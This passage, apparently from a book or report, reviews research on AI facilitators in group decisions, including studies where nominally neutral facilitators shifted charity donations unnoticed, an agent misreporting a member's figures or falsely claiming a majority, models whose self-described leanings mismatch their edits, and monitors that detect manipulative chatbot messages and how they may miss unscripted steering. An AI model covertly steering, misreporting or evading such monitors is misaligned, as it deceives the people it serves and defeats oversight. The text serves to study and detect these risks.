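Johnson and colleagues' second proposal could avoid much of the privacy problem if the software showed the result only to the person in the private room. After the exchange about cooking, for example, a note could point out that the question was about kinship but the answer was about where ingredients come from. The participant could then decide whether to share the idea with the group, and nobody else would need to see the conversation. A private note would not stop people from using the agent against each other, so a group worried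 about that would still have to decide how much of its members' privacy to give up.

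## Facilitators that shifted how groups divided money

Lisa steered its pairs because the researchers instructed it to, but an agent told to stay neutral may also steer a group. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide real donations among charities, with and without an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but groups with one gave less to one of the charities on average. No participant could have noticed this difference, because it appears only in averages over many groups.

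### Nine charities and five-minute discussions

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, ran two studies in November 2025 with 879 online participants, a few of whom took part twice. Participants decided how to divide $7,200 among nine charities, including WildAid, Clean Ocean Action and the Global Fund for Women. Each group discussed three different charities in each of three rounds. In each round, members divided a budget privately, talked in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then divided the budget privately again. Their final answers determined the donations, and groups that agreed more closely counted for more in the total.

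The first study compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as facilitators in 68 groups. All three had the same short instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split.

The second study used only Gemini, in 225 groups. Each group had one round without a facilitator and one with each of two facilitator styles. The summarising facilitator restated members' views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The principles-based facilitator watched for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing too quickly, and usually responded with a question.

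The summarising facilitator was instructed not to suggest allocations, and the principles-based one not to lead or persuade. Participants knew when an AI was present, so they had identity disclosure. An honest disclosure of either facilitator's intent would have described a neutral helper.

### How the consensus score works

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how much people's answers differ on the same item with how much all the answers differ overall. Suppose three members end a discussion with these percentages.

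| Member | Charity A | Charity B | Charity C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Third | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The calculation first compares pairs of figures for the same charity. There are nine pairs, three for each charity. Four differ by 20 points and five match, so the average squared difference is 4 × 400 ÷ 9, or about 178. It then compares all nine figures with one another, regardless of charity, which gives an average squared difference of 600. Alpha is 1 − 178 ÷ 600, or about 0.70. Parisi and colleagues rescaled alpha so that complete agreement scores 100 and the level expected by chance scores 25, which gives this group a score of 78.

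The score rises to 100 if either the third member switches to 60/20/20 or the other two switch to 40/40/20. Charity A gets 60 per cent of the money in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. A facilitator could therefore move a lot of money without changing the average consensus score.

### Less money for one charity

In the second study, the score rose by an average of 28.9 points during discussions without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. Neither facilitator made a significant difference. There was little room for improvement, since the median score after a discussion without a facilitator was already 100.

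The Global Fund for Women's average share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower in rounds with the principles-based facilitator than in rounds with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. A charity that would otherwise have received a third of the round's budget would lose about a sixth of its money if its share fell by 5.5 points.

Parisi and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. They had chosen the number of groups to test consensus. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 possible differences, so chance alone would produce about one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. They report p-values below 0.001, which are harder to attribute to chance, but they don't say whether the test counted the three members of a group separately. If it did, it would overstate the evidence, because people who have just agreed on a split are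 not independent.

The two shifts also confirm each other less than they seem to, because the researchers measured both against the same unfacilitated rounds. If groups in those rounds happened to give unusually large amounts to the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would appear to have steered money away from it. The paper also reports that Gemini raised the share given to an animal welfare charity in the first study, but that study had no unfacilitated rounds, so the researchers had to use people from the other study for comparison. A new experiment with the charities and the expected direction of the shifts specified in advance would give a much firmer answer.

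### People felt included but did not talk more equally

Participants were significantly more likely to prefer having a facilitator than not having one. In explaining why, they mentioned inclusion 196 times across the two facilitator styles, for instance by saying that the facilitator had made sure everyone was heard. Other measures didn't support this impression. On average, participants rated how well the group had heard them 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either style. The variance in how many messages the three members sent, where zero would mean they all sent the same number, was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-based one.

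Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". They also say that people reported greater trust in the process in the conditions that shifted the money. But none of their survey questions were about trust, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. The preference for facilitators is clearer evidence that people can like an agent without realising how it affects their decision.

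Facilitators can bring in quiet members in some settings. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of groups with an AI facilitator, 47 per cent with a human facilitator and 39 per cent with none. The AI facilitator often asked people by name to share what they knew. Unlike these participants, members of the charity groups had all read the same descriptions.

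Wider participation didn't clearly improve the decision. Twenty-three per cent of the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of those with no help, and the difference was not significant.

### How a neutral summary could move money

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggested that facilitators steer groups by repeating members' proposals. If one member suggests an unusual split, the facilitator's summary repeats it in tidier language and from an apparently neutral source. The split can then become an anchor, a number that people adjust from even if they had no good reason to start there. The shifts were also larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, which would give facilitators more unusual proposals to repeat.

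In one group from the first study, Bear suggested giving 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to a charity that houses orphans. Alligator had split everything between the animal charities but offered to change. Gemini restated both proposals and pointed out that Alligator's would leave the orphans with nothing. Bear then said that 50/50 would be fine too. Gemini asked whether the group would be comfortable with 50/50/0, repeated the figures as each member agreed and announced a unanimous decision. Gemini included that split in five messages within a minute and a half.

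Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to give the orphans something, so it did not only push the extreme option. All three members had leaned towards animals from the start and might have reached the same result alone, so the transcript shows how the mechanism could work but not that it changed this group's decision.

A summary can also introduce an error. In another group, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, asked for percentages in a fixed order, with a rainforest charity first. A member named Swan typed "40-40-20" in a different order, then explained that the rainforest should get 20. The facilitator recorded the rainforest's share as 40 and proposed giving the charity 21 per cent. With the correct figure, the same method would have given 14 per cent. The round ended four seconds later, so the mistake probably did no harm, but members in a hurry could easily have accepted it. Tomas faced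 a similar problem in the supplier chat, where he gave in to a majority that the agent had misreported.

Anchoring on repeated unusual proposals would lower a charity's average share only if most of those proposals were low, and the paper doesn't report whether they were. The anchoring explanation also fits the summarising facilitator best, although the principles-based one was associated with the larger shift. The principles-based facilitator mostly asked people to confirm that they really agreed, give reasons or respond to each other. Those questions may have hurt a charity whose work was harder to justify in a short chat, though this is only a guess. In one group without a facilitator, a member called the Global Fund for Women "too vague". Testing the guess would require comparing rounds in which the agent did and didn't ask for reasons.

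*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 written opinions about public issues and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. A member with an unusual view might therefore gain influence when an AI summarises three people's messages but lose it when the AI summarises three hundred opinions.

Better instructions may not solve the problem. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The models' answers to questions about their own views did not reliably predict the shift, since they gave positive answers about atheism but tended to edit posts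 against it. An agent's description of its own leanings could therefore mislead a group.

### Why a single group cannot see the shift

Suppose four groups without a facilitator give a charity 10, 25, 35 and 50 per cent of their money, and four groups with one give it 5, 20, 30 and 43 per cent. The averages are 30 and 24.5 per cent, a difference of 5.5 points. But the group that gave 20 per cent has no reason to suspect from its own result that the facilitator influenced it, because some groups without a facilitator gave less and others gave more.

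As in the supplier chat, comparing members' views before and after the discussion wouldn't settle the matter either. Even a comparison of many groups works best if researchers randomly choose which discussions have a facilitator, so that those with and without one are similar on average. Otherwise the comparison could mislead, for instance if people mainly turned on the facilitator for difficult decisions.

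Most teams could not hold enough meetings to detect a shift of 5.5 percentage points. If the shares that groups give to a charity have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 117 groups with the facilitator and 117 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift at the usual significance threshold. A team that met once a week would need four and a half years to hold 234 meetings, and its decisions would have to be comparable throughout.

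The same method can detect steering by people. Spada and Vreeland (2013) found in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* that human moderators could significantly influence participants' attitudes and behaviour by expressing views in a limited way. An earlier version of their paper, *Participatory Decision Making* (2010), describes a class of 107 students who talked in groups of about five before voting on their own writing and exam requirements. Parisi and colleagues didn't test human facilitators, so their results don't establish whether an AI steers more than a person would.

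In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected on a policy with an AI's guidance before a group discussion changed their position by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.24 in a control group. This comparison can measure the AI's influence but doesn't show whether it was undue. The paper acknowledges that the AI may have helped people think or may have steered them. To find out which, researchers would also have to examine what the AI told people and whether its reasons were sound.

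### The facilitator that wrote less was linked to the larger shift

A participation display would have given the charity groups a poor picture of the facilitators' influence. In the second study, the summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186.1 of the 314.5 words in a discussion, or 59 per cent. The principles-based facilitator wrote an average of 119.9 of 252.3 words, or about 48 per cent.

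| Facilitator | Share of messages | Share of words | Reduction in the Global Fund for Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 23% | 59% | 3.8 points |
| Principles-based | 22% | 48% | 5.5 points |

A display of word share would have ranked the summarising facilitator as more influential than the other, but on this measure it was less influential. A display of message counts would have made both look harmless, because each sent slightly less than 25 per cent of the messages, the equal share in a group of three people and one agent.

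The paper doesn't test whether the 1.7-point gap between the two facilitators could be due to chance, and the ranking might differ for another charity. Still, an agent that wrote about half the words barely changed how much the group agreed, and nobody could have inferred from its word or message count which charity might lose money.

### Telling a group about past groups

An interface could show group members the results of an audit, a test in which many groups made the same decisions with and without that facilitator. It can't honestly tell three people that the facilitator moved their own decision by 5.5 points, but a notice might read, "In tests with 150 groups, people using this assistant gave about 5 points less to women's rights charities." The notice should also state how uncertain the estimate is and which version of the agent the auditors tested, because a new model or prompt could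 behave differently.

The charity study made this kind of comparison easy because every group considered the same nine charities. Few companies will have hundreds of groups choosing between Aldane and Brock. Auditors could instead use invented supplier decisions and look for general patterns, such as whether an agent favours existing suppliers, the first option mentioned or the option described with the most numbers. They could pay volunteers to take part so that they don't have to collect a company's real decisions, although volunteers might care less about the outcome than employees would.

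Members may struggle to use the notice. If every group added 5.5 points back to the charity, the average would be right, but some groups would be correcting for a shift that never happened to them. The notice could itself anchor the group's decision. It would be safer to ask whether anyone has overlooked a reason to support that charity, and then let the group decide.

An audit may be more useful to the operator, who can fix the cause. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. For posts about abortion, Grok's explanations supported the writer's position more often when the writer was pro-life than pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to the model. X could change that guideline once, whereas a warning would leave millions of readers to correct for the bias themselves.

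Some facilitators also keep records that would help an auditor look for causes. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a facilitator that follows 53 written rules and cites the ones it used each time it decides to speak or stay silent. Its rules favour asking questions over suggesting sets of numbers, which could anchor a group. If the model cites its rules accurately, an auditor could see which rule led to a message, but not how the message affected the decision.

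Liu and colleagues tested the facilitator in 462 conversations, and people reported less friction than with earlier versions that followed hand-written prompts. In the policy discussions, people moved 0.15 points on a five-point scale towards the proposal under debate, with both the old and the new facilitators. Every group had a facilitator, so the experiment can't show how much of that movement the facilitators caused.

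### A bot that disclosed its own error rate

An older experiment gives some idea of how people might respond to statistics from past groups. In *Inform, Explain, or Control*, Do, Kong and colleagues (2023) put a simple program called FacilitatorBot into 40 group chats, where 163 people wrote adverts for a bake sale. After 8 and 16 minutes, the bot privately told each member whether they were contributing as much as the others. It then added one of three disclosures or, in a baseline version, nothing.

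The first disclosure told people that, based on past groups, the bot's judgment was "correct 77 out of 100 times". The second explained the judgment by showing the person's number of messages and unique words alongside the average for the others. The third let people make the bot more or less sensitive to their own silence. This setting had no effect on the bot because it was included to test the feeling of control.

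| Version | Understood how the bot judged people (out of 7) | Contribution to the discussion, weighted by quality | Rating of group experience (out of 7) | Quality of the advert (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.34 | 35.6 | 6.35 | 2.92 |
| Explanation | 5.68 | 51.7 | 6.59 | 3.12 |
| Control | 4.33 | 49.3 | 5.52 | 2.80 |
| No disclosure | 4.55 | 47.4 | 6.54 | 3.95 |

The explanation helped understanding the most. People who saw the accuracy figure contributed significantly less than those who saw the explanation. One participant pointed out that anyone who disagreed with the bot could assume its judgment was among the 23 per cent it got wrong. An audit notice could have the same weakness, since a group can always assume that the average shift happened to other groups.

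The control option made the experience worse, especially for people the bot had not called quiet. Some worried that less active colleagues would use the setting to avoid contributing. They had reason to worry, because 6 of the 16 people the bot had called quiet turned its sensitivity down, compared with 7 of the 74 others.

Groups that received no extra disclosure wrote the best adverts. Their advantage was significant only over the control version, and each version had just ten groups. Still, some participants did find the messages distracting. Do and colleagues suggest waiting for a pause and not repeating information. An audit notice could appear before the discussion starts, when members can still decide whether they want the facilitator.

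All three disclosures covered how the bot judged people's participation, not how it had affected the advert, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing that effect would protect a decision. It does show that members can understand an agent better without producing better work.

### Private advice and messages to everyone

Another problem was that several people couldn't judge how well FacilitatorBot worked because they didn't know what it had told the others in private messages. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) compared private facilitation with messages that the whole group could see.

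In this experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked. An AI facilitator could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't told which candidate was best. Some groups had one facilitator that wrote to everyone, some had a separate private facilitator for each member, and the rest had none.

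All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 per cent) and in 26 of 46 groups with either kind of facilitator (56.5 per cent). Because the task had a correct answer, the comparison can show that the influence helped, which the charity study could not. But part of the gain may have come from greater agreement, because facilitated groups were also more likely to vote unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if all its members chose the best candidate.

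People rated the group-wide facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, including how much it felt like a collaborator. Some people with private facilitators disliked that the facilitator "had different responses for every group member". They had good reason to be wary, since nobody could check whether the private advice was consistent or pushed members in the same direction.

Córdova and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when the facilitator addressed everyone, although with 46 groups per condition they could have missed a moderate difference. Group-wide messages are therefore a sensible default for summaries and counterarguments, because other members can correct them. Encouragement for a quiet person is better sent privately, to spare them some embarrassment. A short note telling the group that the facilitator has invited someone to speak, without naming them, would disclose the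 intervention while protecting that person's privacy.

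## Tracing which decisions an agent shaped

An audit of many groups can estimate how an agent tends to shift decisions, but the members of one group may want to know which parts of their own decision it shaped. In May 2026, *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* introduced CoTrace, a program that tries to work this out from the record of a conversation. It finds the conditions that people and an AI set for a piece of work and scores who contributed to each. CoTrace works on ordinary conversations, unlike the word and concept scores that Chen and colleagues calculated, which depend on people describing the same figure many times. So far its developers have tested it only on conversations between two participants.

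### How CoTrace scores a contribution

CoTrace relies on language models for most of the work, which it does in four stages.

1. It splits the conversation into goals and actions. A goal is something the participants want to produce, such as a choice of supplier, and it can contain smaller goals. An action is the smallest thing a speaker does in a message, so a message that asks for a price and rejects a supplier contains two. A model labels each action as shaping (proposing ideas, conditions or directions), executing (carrying out the work) or neither.
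2. It lists the requirements for each goal. A requirement is a condition that anyone could check with a yes or a no, such as "the supplier must deliver within five days". CoTrace records who created each requirement and who later changed or dropped it.
3. It looks for the actions that influenced each requirement. Software first discards earlier messages whose meaning is too far from that of the message that created the requirement. A model then scores the remaining actions. A direct contribution, which explicitly creates, changes or fulfils the requirement, scores 4 or 5. An indirect contribution, which provides context that leads someone else to create it, scores 1 to 3. An unrelated action scores 0.
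4. It adds up the scores.

The formula for the last stage is:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ 1[role(a) = ρ] × I(a → r), summed over every action a in Aₚ

Here p is a participant, ρ (rho) is a role, either shaping or executing, and r is a requirement. Aₚ is the set of the participant's actions, and a is one of them. I(a → r) is the influence score of that action on the requirement, from 0 to 5. The term 1[role(a) = ρ] is 1 if the action has role ρ and 0 otherwise, so only actions in that role count. M is the participant's total influence on one requirement in one role. To score a whole goal, CoTrace adds M across the goal's requirements.

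### Scoring the supplier chat

Suppose Nadia works out what a late delivery would cost and writes that the supplier must deliver at least 98 per cent of orders on time. Owen then posts both suppliers' delivery records. The trace for this requirement might look like this, with invented scores.

| Message | Action | Role | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The agent asks what a late delivery would cost | Shaping | 3 (indirect) |
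| 10 | Nadia works out the cost | Executing | 2 (indirect) |
| 12 | Nadia requires 98 per cent on-time delivery | Shaping | 5 (direct) |
| 14 | Owen posts the delivery records | Executing | 4 (direct) |

The agent has a shaping score of 3 and Nadia has 5, so the agent's share of the shaping is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. Counting authored messages would credit the agent with 3 of the 40 messages in the whole chat, and recording who wrote the requirement would give it no credit.

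The total for the whole goal can still mislead. Suppose Hanna also sets a price limit (5 points), and Owen requires recyclable packaging (5 points) after a remark by Hanna (2 points). The agent now has 3 of the 20 shaping points across all three requirements, or 15 per cent. But if Aldane and Brock both meet the price limit and use recyclable packaging, they differ only on the delivery requirement, which the agent prompted. The formula gives every requirement the same weight, regardless of how much it affected the choice. An interface would be more informative if it showed each requirement separately and highlighted any that ruled out an option.

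### Influence that sets no requirement

The original chat also contained influence that CoTrace would probably miss. The agent's false summary led Tomas to give in, but it didn't influence any requirement, because it set no condition that a supplier had to meet.

CoTrace also tells its models to exclude advice, one-off decisions and anything qualified with "ideally" or "maybe". Groups often weigh such considerations without making them binding. If Nadia had said only that late deliveries worried her, the program might have found no delivery requirement to trace. It can trace a reason that becomes a requirement, but it isn't designed to detect conformity pressure.

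A different kind of link could help with the false summary. *Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) proposes that when a team uses AI to interpret what research participants said, every theme or summary should link to the quotes behind it. In the supplier chat, a claim that most of the group favoured Brock would need links to quotes from at least three colleagues, and the agent could have found them only from Owen and Nadia. Tomas could check this in a few seconds.

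### Who set the goals in 638 conversations

The researchers ran CoTrace on 638 logs of people working with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI did 11 to 26 per cent of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task, and almost all of the execution. It rarely set the overall goal, but its share was larger for smaller goals and largest for individual requirements. In data analysis, it eventually created more requirements than the users did.

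An AI agent that shapes only a small part of a decision can still strongly affect the outcome, because the outcome may depend on a detail. For example, someone who has decided to buy from the most reliable supplier may not notice that the agent chose how to measure reliability.

To see how indirect influence works, one researcher examined 30 requirements that users had written. In 18 cases, the user had added a condition because of something the AI supplied, such as a draft, background information or a plan. The comparison table in the supplier chat could have had the same effect. A column for late deliveries might prompt someone to set a limit on them, but nobody would think to limit price rises if the table didn't mention them.

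The researchers also ran simulations in which AI models played both the user and the assistant. When the simulated user gave vague instructions, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31 to 70 per cent. A group that tells its agent to "look into suppliers" may therefore hand over more decisions than it realises.

In another simulation, assistants that had to send a message before each use of a tool contributed directly to 42.9 per cent of requirements, compared with 24.5 per cent for assistants that could act without explaining themselves first. This form of disclosure might therefore give an agent more influence over the people who read its messages. However, CoTrace counts only what someone states in the conversation. Assistants that acted without explanation could have made many of the same choices without leaving a requirement to count, so their scores may underestimate their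 influence.

### How often the trace is right

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and accepted 96.6 per cent of the goals, 92.2 per cent of the requirements and 95.1 per cent of the influence labels. These figures cover only what the program found, so they don't measure how much of the AI's influence it missed.

Six of the nine incorrect influence labels credited the wrong participant. These errors matter because a group would consult the trace to find out who shaped each requirement. In some cases, a user had set a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirements, but CoTrace gave the user most of the credit for shaping them.

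The results also depend on which model acts as the judge. CoTrace mainly uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet the same list of actions, the two models' requirements overlapped by 70 per cent on average, measured by the actions each model linked to its requirements. With a small Llama model, the overlap was only 28 per cent.

The researchers also tested how much errors would affect their findings by randomly corrupting 30 per cent of the labels. The AI's overall share of goal-shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points. Random errors largely cancel out in research on hundreds of conversations, but a single error can matter much more to four colleagues looking at a trace of one chat. If the judge gave the agent's question about late deliveries a score of 1 instead of 3, the agent's share of that requirement would fall from 37.5 to 16.7 per cent.

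### What people learned from their own traces

Ten people planned a trip with an AI, rated each side's contribution on a five-point scale, and rated it again after seeing a CoTrace analysis of their conversation. The paper's summary reports a shift of nearly 2 points in how people saw the contributions, which refers to execution, or how much of the work each side carried out. On average, people lowered their own execution rating by 1.8 points and raised the AI's by 0.5.

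Their views on who had shaped the goals changed less consistently. Ratings of how much the AI had shaped them moved by an average of 1.6 points, some up and some down, for a net fall of 0.4. People's ratings of their own role rose by 0.2. So the trace changed people's minds, but it didn't generally lead them to think the AI had shaped more of their goals than they had thought.

Nine of the ten participants said it had helped them notice something new. One was surprised by "how much the tool was making decisions without me explicitly stating them". The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have moved their ratings towards the scores on the screen. Showing some participants a trace with deliberately wrong scores would have tested this.

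One participant objected that the analysis left out their work in choosing among the AI's suggestions: "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items." This is a serious problem for group decisions, where members mostly choose between options. A trace that attributes each decision to whoever proposed the options could make the agent look more influential than it was.

### Marks on a shared document

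Many groups finish by writing something together, such as a recommendation to their manager. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows readers how AI contributed to a document, with marks that resemble traces of pen-and-paper editing.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Masking tape | The AI wrote this passage. Crumpled or torn tape shows where the writer cut or added words |
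| Smudge | The AI reworked existing text |
| Eraser crumbs | The writer gave the AI an instruction here. Clicking reveals it |
| Glue residue | The writer removed an AI passage from here |
| Stencil marks | The AI gave feedback, which the writer either used (solid) or didn't (hollow) |

The glue and stencil marks can reveal indirect contributions. In one example, a student asks an AI for an outline, deletes it and writes an essay with much the same structure. Highlighting the AI's sentences would not show the outline's influence, but a reader who clicks on the glue residue can see the outline and compare it with the essay.

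Siddiqui and colleagues tested the marks on 70 people whose work involved writing, such as teachers and journalists. Everyone read a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT. Half saw the marks, and the others saw the AI's sentences highlighted beside the full chat log. People who saw the marks correctly answered an average of 4.29 out of 7 questions about the essay and how the writer had used AI, compared with 2.86 for the others.

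People with the chat log still felt almost as well informed. They rated whether they had enough information about the writing process at 5.24 out of 7, compared with 5.74 for people with the marks. Group members given the full transcript might likewise feel informed without having learned much.

DraftMarks assumes that one writer and one AI take turns. It labels text as human if it can match it to keystrokes, and as AI-generated otherwise. A paragraph that Hanna pasted from her own notes in another program would therefore appear under masking tape, as AI-generated, while an argument that Tomas retyped from his private channel would appear as his own work.

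Among readers, teachers liked the detail, but academic reviewers mostly saw it as extra work. One reviewer didn't object to AI help with the writing but said, "I care about AI in the idea phase". Colleagues reading a recommendation would probably feel the same, so CoTrace's requirements are more relevant to them than a record of who worded each sentence.

The marks can expose a writer's hesitation or heavy reliance on AI. DraftMarks records the writing process only with the writer's permission, but a shared document would need permission from everyone. In another co-writing experiment, *Plotania* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that showing attribution made writers more aware of the AI's contributions, but also anxious about their identity and less willing to use the AI.

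### From two participants to a group

CoTrace's arithmetic would work for any number of people, since each participant gets a separate score. Deciding what counts as the group's requirement is harder. If Nadia writes to three colleagues that a supplier must deliver 98 per cent of orders on time, that is only a proposal until they accept it, whereas it would be a requirement as soon as she told a chatbot she was using alone. If two of her colleagues don't reply, a language model can only estimate whether their silence means agreement.

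Parallel threads are another problem because CoTrace processes a conversation in blocks of four turns. In a busy group chat, four consecutive messages might belong to three different discussions, and a reply might refer to something from an hour earlier. The filter that discards messages on distant topics could also remove real influence. If the agent wrote "we have five minutes left" and Hanna then dropped her price limit, the two messages would have little meaning in common, so the filter might prevent the model from comparing them.

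In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) studied a larger team, in which one scientist and several AI agents ran three experiments at an X-ray facility. An audit program traced each decision back to the ideas and evidence behind it, keeping a link only if at least two of three AI checks agreed. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's contribution.

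The study also shows how message counts can mislead. The scientist wrote 58 to 72 per cent of the messages whose main purpose was to propose an idea. But a message can contain many ideas, and when the program counted ideas individually, the scientist had proposed only about a fifth of them. In the third experiment, the lead agent wrote 42 messages that were mainly ideas but proposed 283 ideas in total.

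A person who checked whole chains, from the original contribution to the decision or correction that followed, confirmed 62 to 86 per cent of them, depending on the type of chain. Two AI models from a different company confirmed 79 to 94 per cent. The checkers most often rejected the link between a decision and the idea it took up, which is the link a group would most want to see.

A trace with several links inevitably loses some accuracy. In the supplier chat, it would have to connect the agent's question to Nadia's calculation, the calculation to her requirement, and the requirement to the final choice. If each link had a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors were independent, the whole trace would be right about 86 per cent of the time.

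Luthra and colleagues had a record of every message between the scientist and the agents, which few groups have. Most groups' records would lack conversations held in private channels, such as the rooms where Johnson and colleagues let people consult the agent. Logging those conversations would complete the record but reduce privacy.

### A plausible link and a cause

Even if the log were complete and the reader made no mistakes, a trace would show only that the agent's question came before Nadia's requirement and was about the same subject, not that the question caused the requirement.

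Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who labels the finished transcript of an AI agent's failed task cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to return to a saved point in the task, change only the part of the history they suspect, and let the agent continue.

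Replaying a run from a saved state is hard to do properly even with software. In one of their tests, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states that appeared identical to the originals. When the simulated tools failed 20 per cent of the time, 20 of the 24 diverged from the original run, because the saved copies omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers.

An AI judge could instead estimate what would have happened without the agent, but Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, give reason to doubt such estimates. They asked language models to predict whether teams of AI agents would still succeed at a task if some members were missing, and then ran the teams without those members. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases. The judges usually expected success where the team failed, so they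 underestimated the missing agents' contributions. More capable judges were not consistently more accurate.

These error rates may not carry over to CoTrace, because predicting whether a software team will succeed is different from judging what prompted a person's requirement. Researchers could also check the software teams by running them again, which they can't do with a real group.

The wording of a trace should reflect this uncertainty. "Nadia set this requirement after the agent asked about late deliveries", with links to both messages, is a claim that anyone can check, whereas "The agent shaped 37.5 per cent of this requirement" sounds like a measurement. Nadia could add whether she had already been thinking about late deliveries, although people don't always know what influenced them.

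### Responsibility for the decision

A trace also does not determine what people should do with the information. In the CoTrace research, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants reviewed logs of other students using AI for an assignment. They identified broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student's work a score of 0 while the other left it at 100.

Ye argued in September 2026 that no trace can settle such questions, because responsibility depends on the obligations that come with a role. For example, a peer reviewer might include an objection that an AI suggested. The trace would look the same whether or not the reviewer had checked the objection and could defend it. If the reviewer has checked it and can defend it, its origin matters little. Otherwise, it is what Ye calls an "unowned judgment", one that affects a decision although nobody is prepared to vouch for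 it.

The opposite mistake is to hold the nearest person responsible for a judgment they barely controlled. Hanna might send the final order to Brock and be held responsible for the choice, even though the agent's summary and table strongly influenced it. A trace could help Hanna explain what happened, but it wouldn't show whether Hanna should have checked the summary.

Ye suggests that institutions identify the judgments that need a clear human owner, who must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and correct mistakes. This would require much less logging than a complete trace. In the supplier chat, Nadia could explain why late deliveries mattered, having done the calculation. If someone had also needed to vouch for the claim that most of the group favoured Brock, that person would have had to count how many did.

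## Warnings shown while an agent is steering

A live warning reaches people while they can still change their minds, whereas a trace can explain a group's decision only after it is made. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads a person's conversation with an AI and warns them when a message looks manipulative. In an experiment, people who got these warnings followed fewer of the AI's suggestions, though they were no better at pointing out manipulation. Each of the 150 participants talked to an AI alone, so the results don't show how a group would respond.

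### What AI Watchdog looks for

AI Watchdog flags five "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer people against their own interests.

| Category | What the program looks for | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Empty flattery | Praising the person's taste before making a suggestion |
| Brand bias | Warmer or longer treatment of one option | Calling one hotel "a boutique gem" and giving the other a single plain sentence |
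| Anthropomorphisation | Claims to feelings, memories or experiences | Claiming to remember the smell of bread |
| Sneaking | A new topic presented as though it followed naturally | Slipping something the person never asked about into an answer |
| Harmful generation | Encouraging disregard for health, safety or privacy, or stating falsehoods as fact | Suggesting that a work presentation include clients' names |

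These categories would not work well in the supplier chat. The agent's question about late deliveries was useful, but the program might flag it as sneaking because nobody had raised the topic. The agent's claim that most members favoured Brock was a falsehood stated as fact, but the program judges each reply using only the message before it, so it could not count who favoured Brock.

### Independence and accuracy

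The program is separate from the AI it watches. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a chatbot's provider may not want to expose its own product's steering, an incentive that an outside monitor lacks. They also chose a classifier (the model that sorts messages into categories) with publicly downloadable weights, so a future version could run on the user's own device and keep conversations private. In the experiment, it ran on the researchers' server, inside a web page built to imitate a browser extension.

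The researchers tried nine models on 90 conversation turns each and chose Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose labels for which turns contained a dark pattern matched their script 92 per cent of the time. The match rate fell to about 80 per cent in the experiment. Some fall is normal, because the best of nine results on a small test is likely to be partly luck.

Even 80 per cent may overstate the classifier's performance, because the chatbot was scripted to give the less favoured hotel exactly one plain sentence and the classifier was instructed to look for that imbalance. An agent that steers without a script might be harder to detect.

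An independent monitor also has to infer an agent's purpose from its words. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, avoided this problem by having their agent record its planned tactic before each reply and basing the warnings on that record. They had first tried a classifier that saw only the text. When two researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and the classifier barely agreed with either of them. Warnings based on an agent's own plans can be more accurate, but they require the cooperation of the operator, who has little reason to give it if they want to hide the steering.

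### The experiment with early and live warnings

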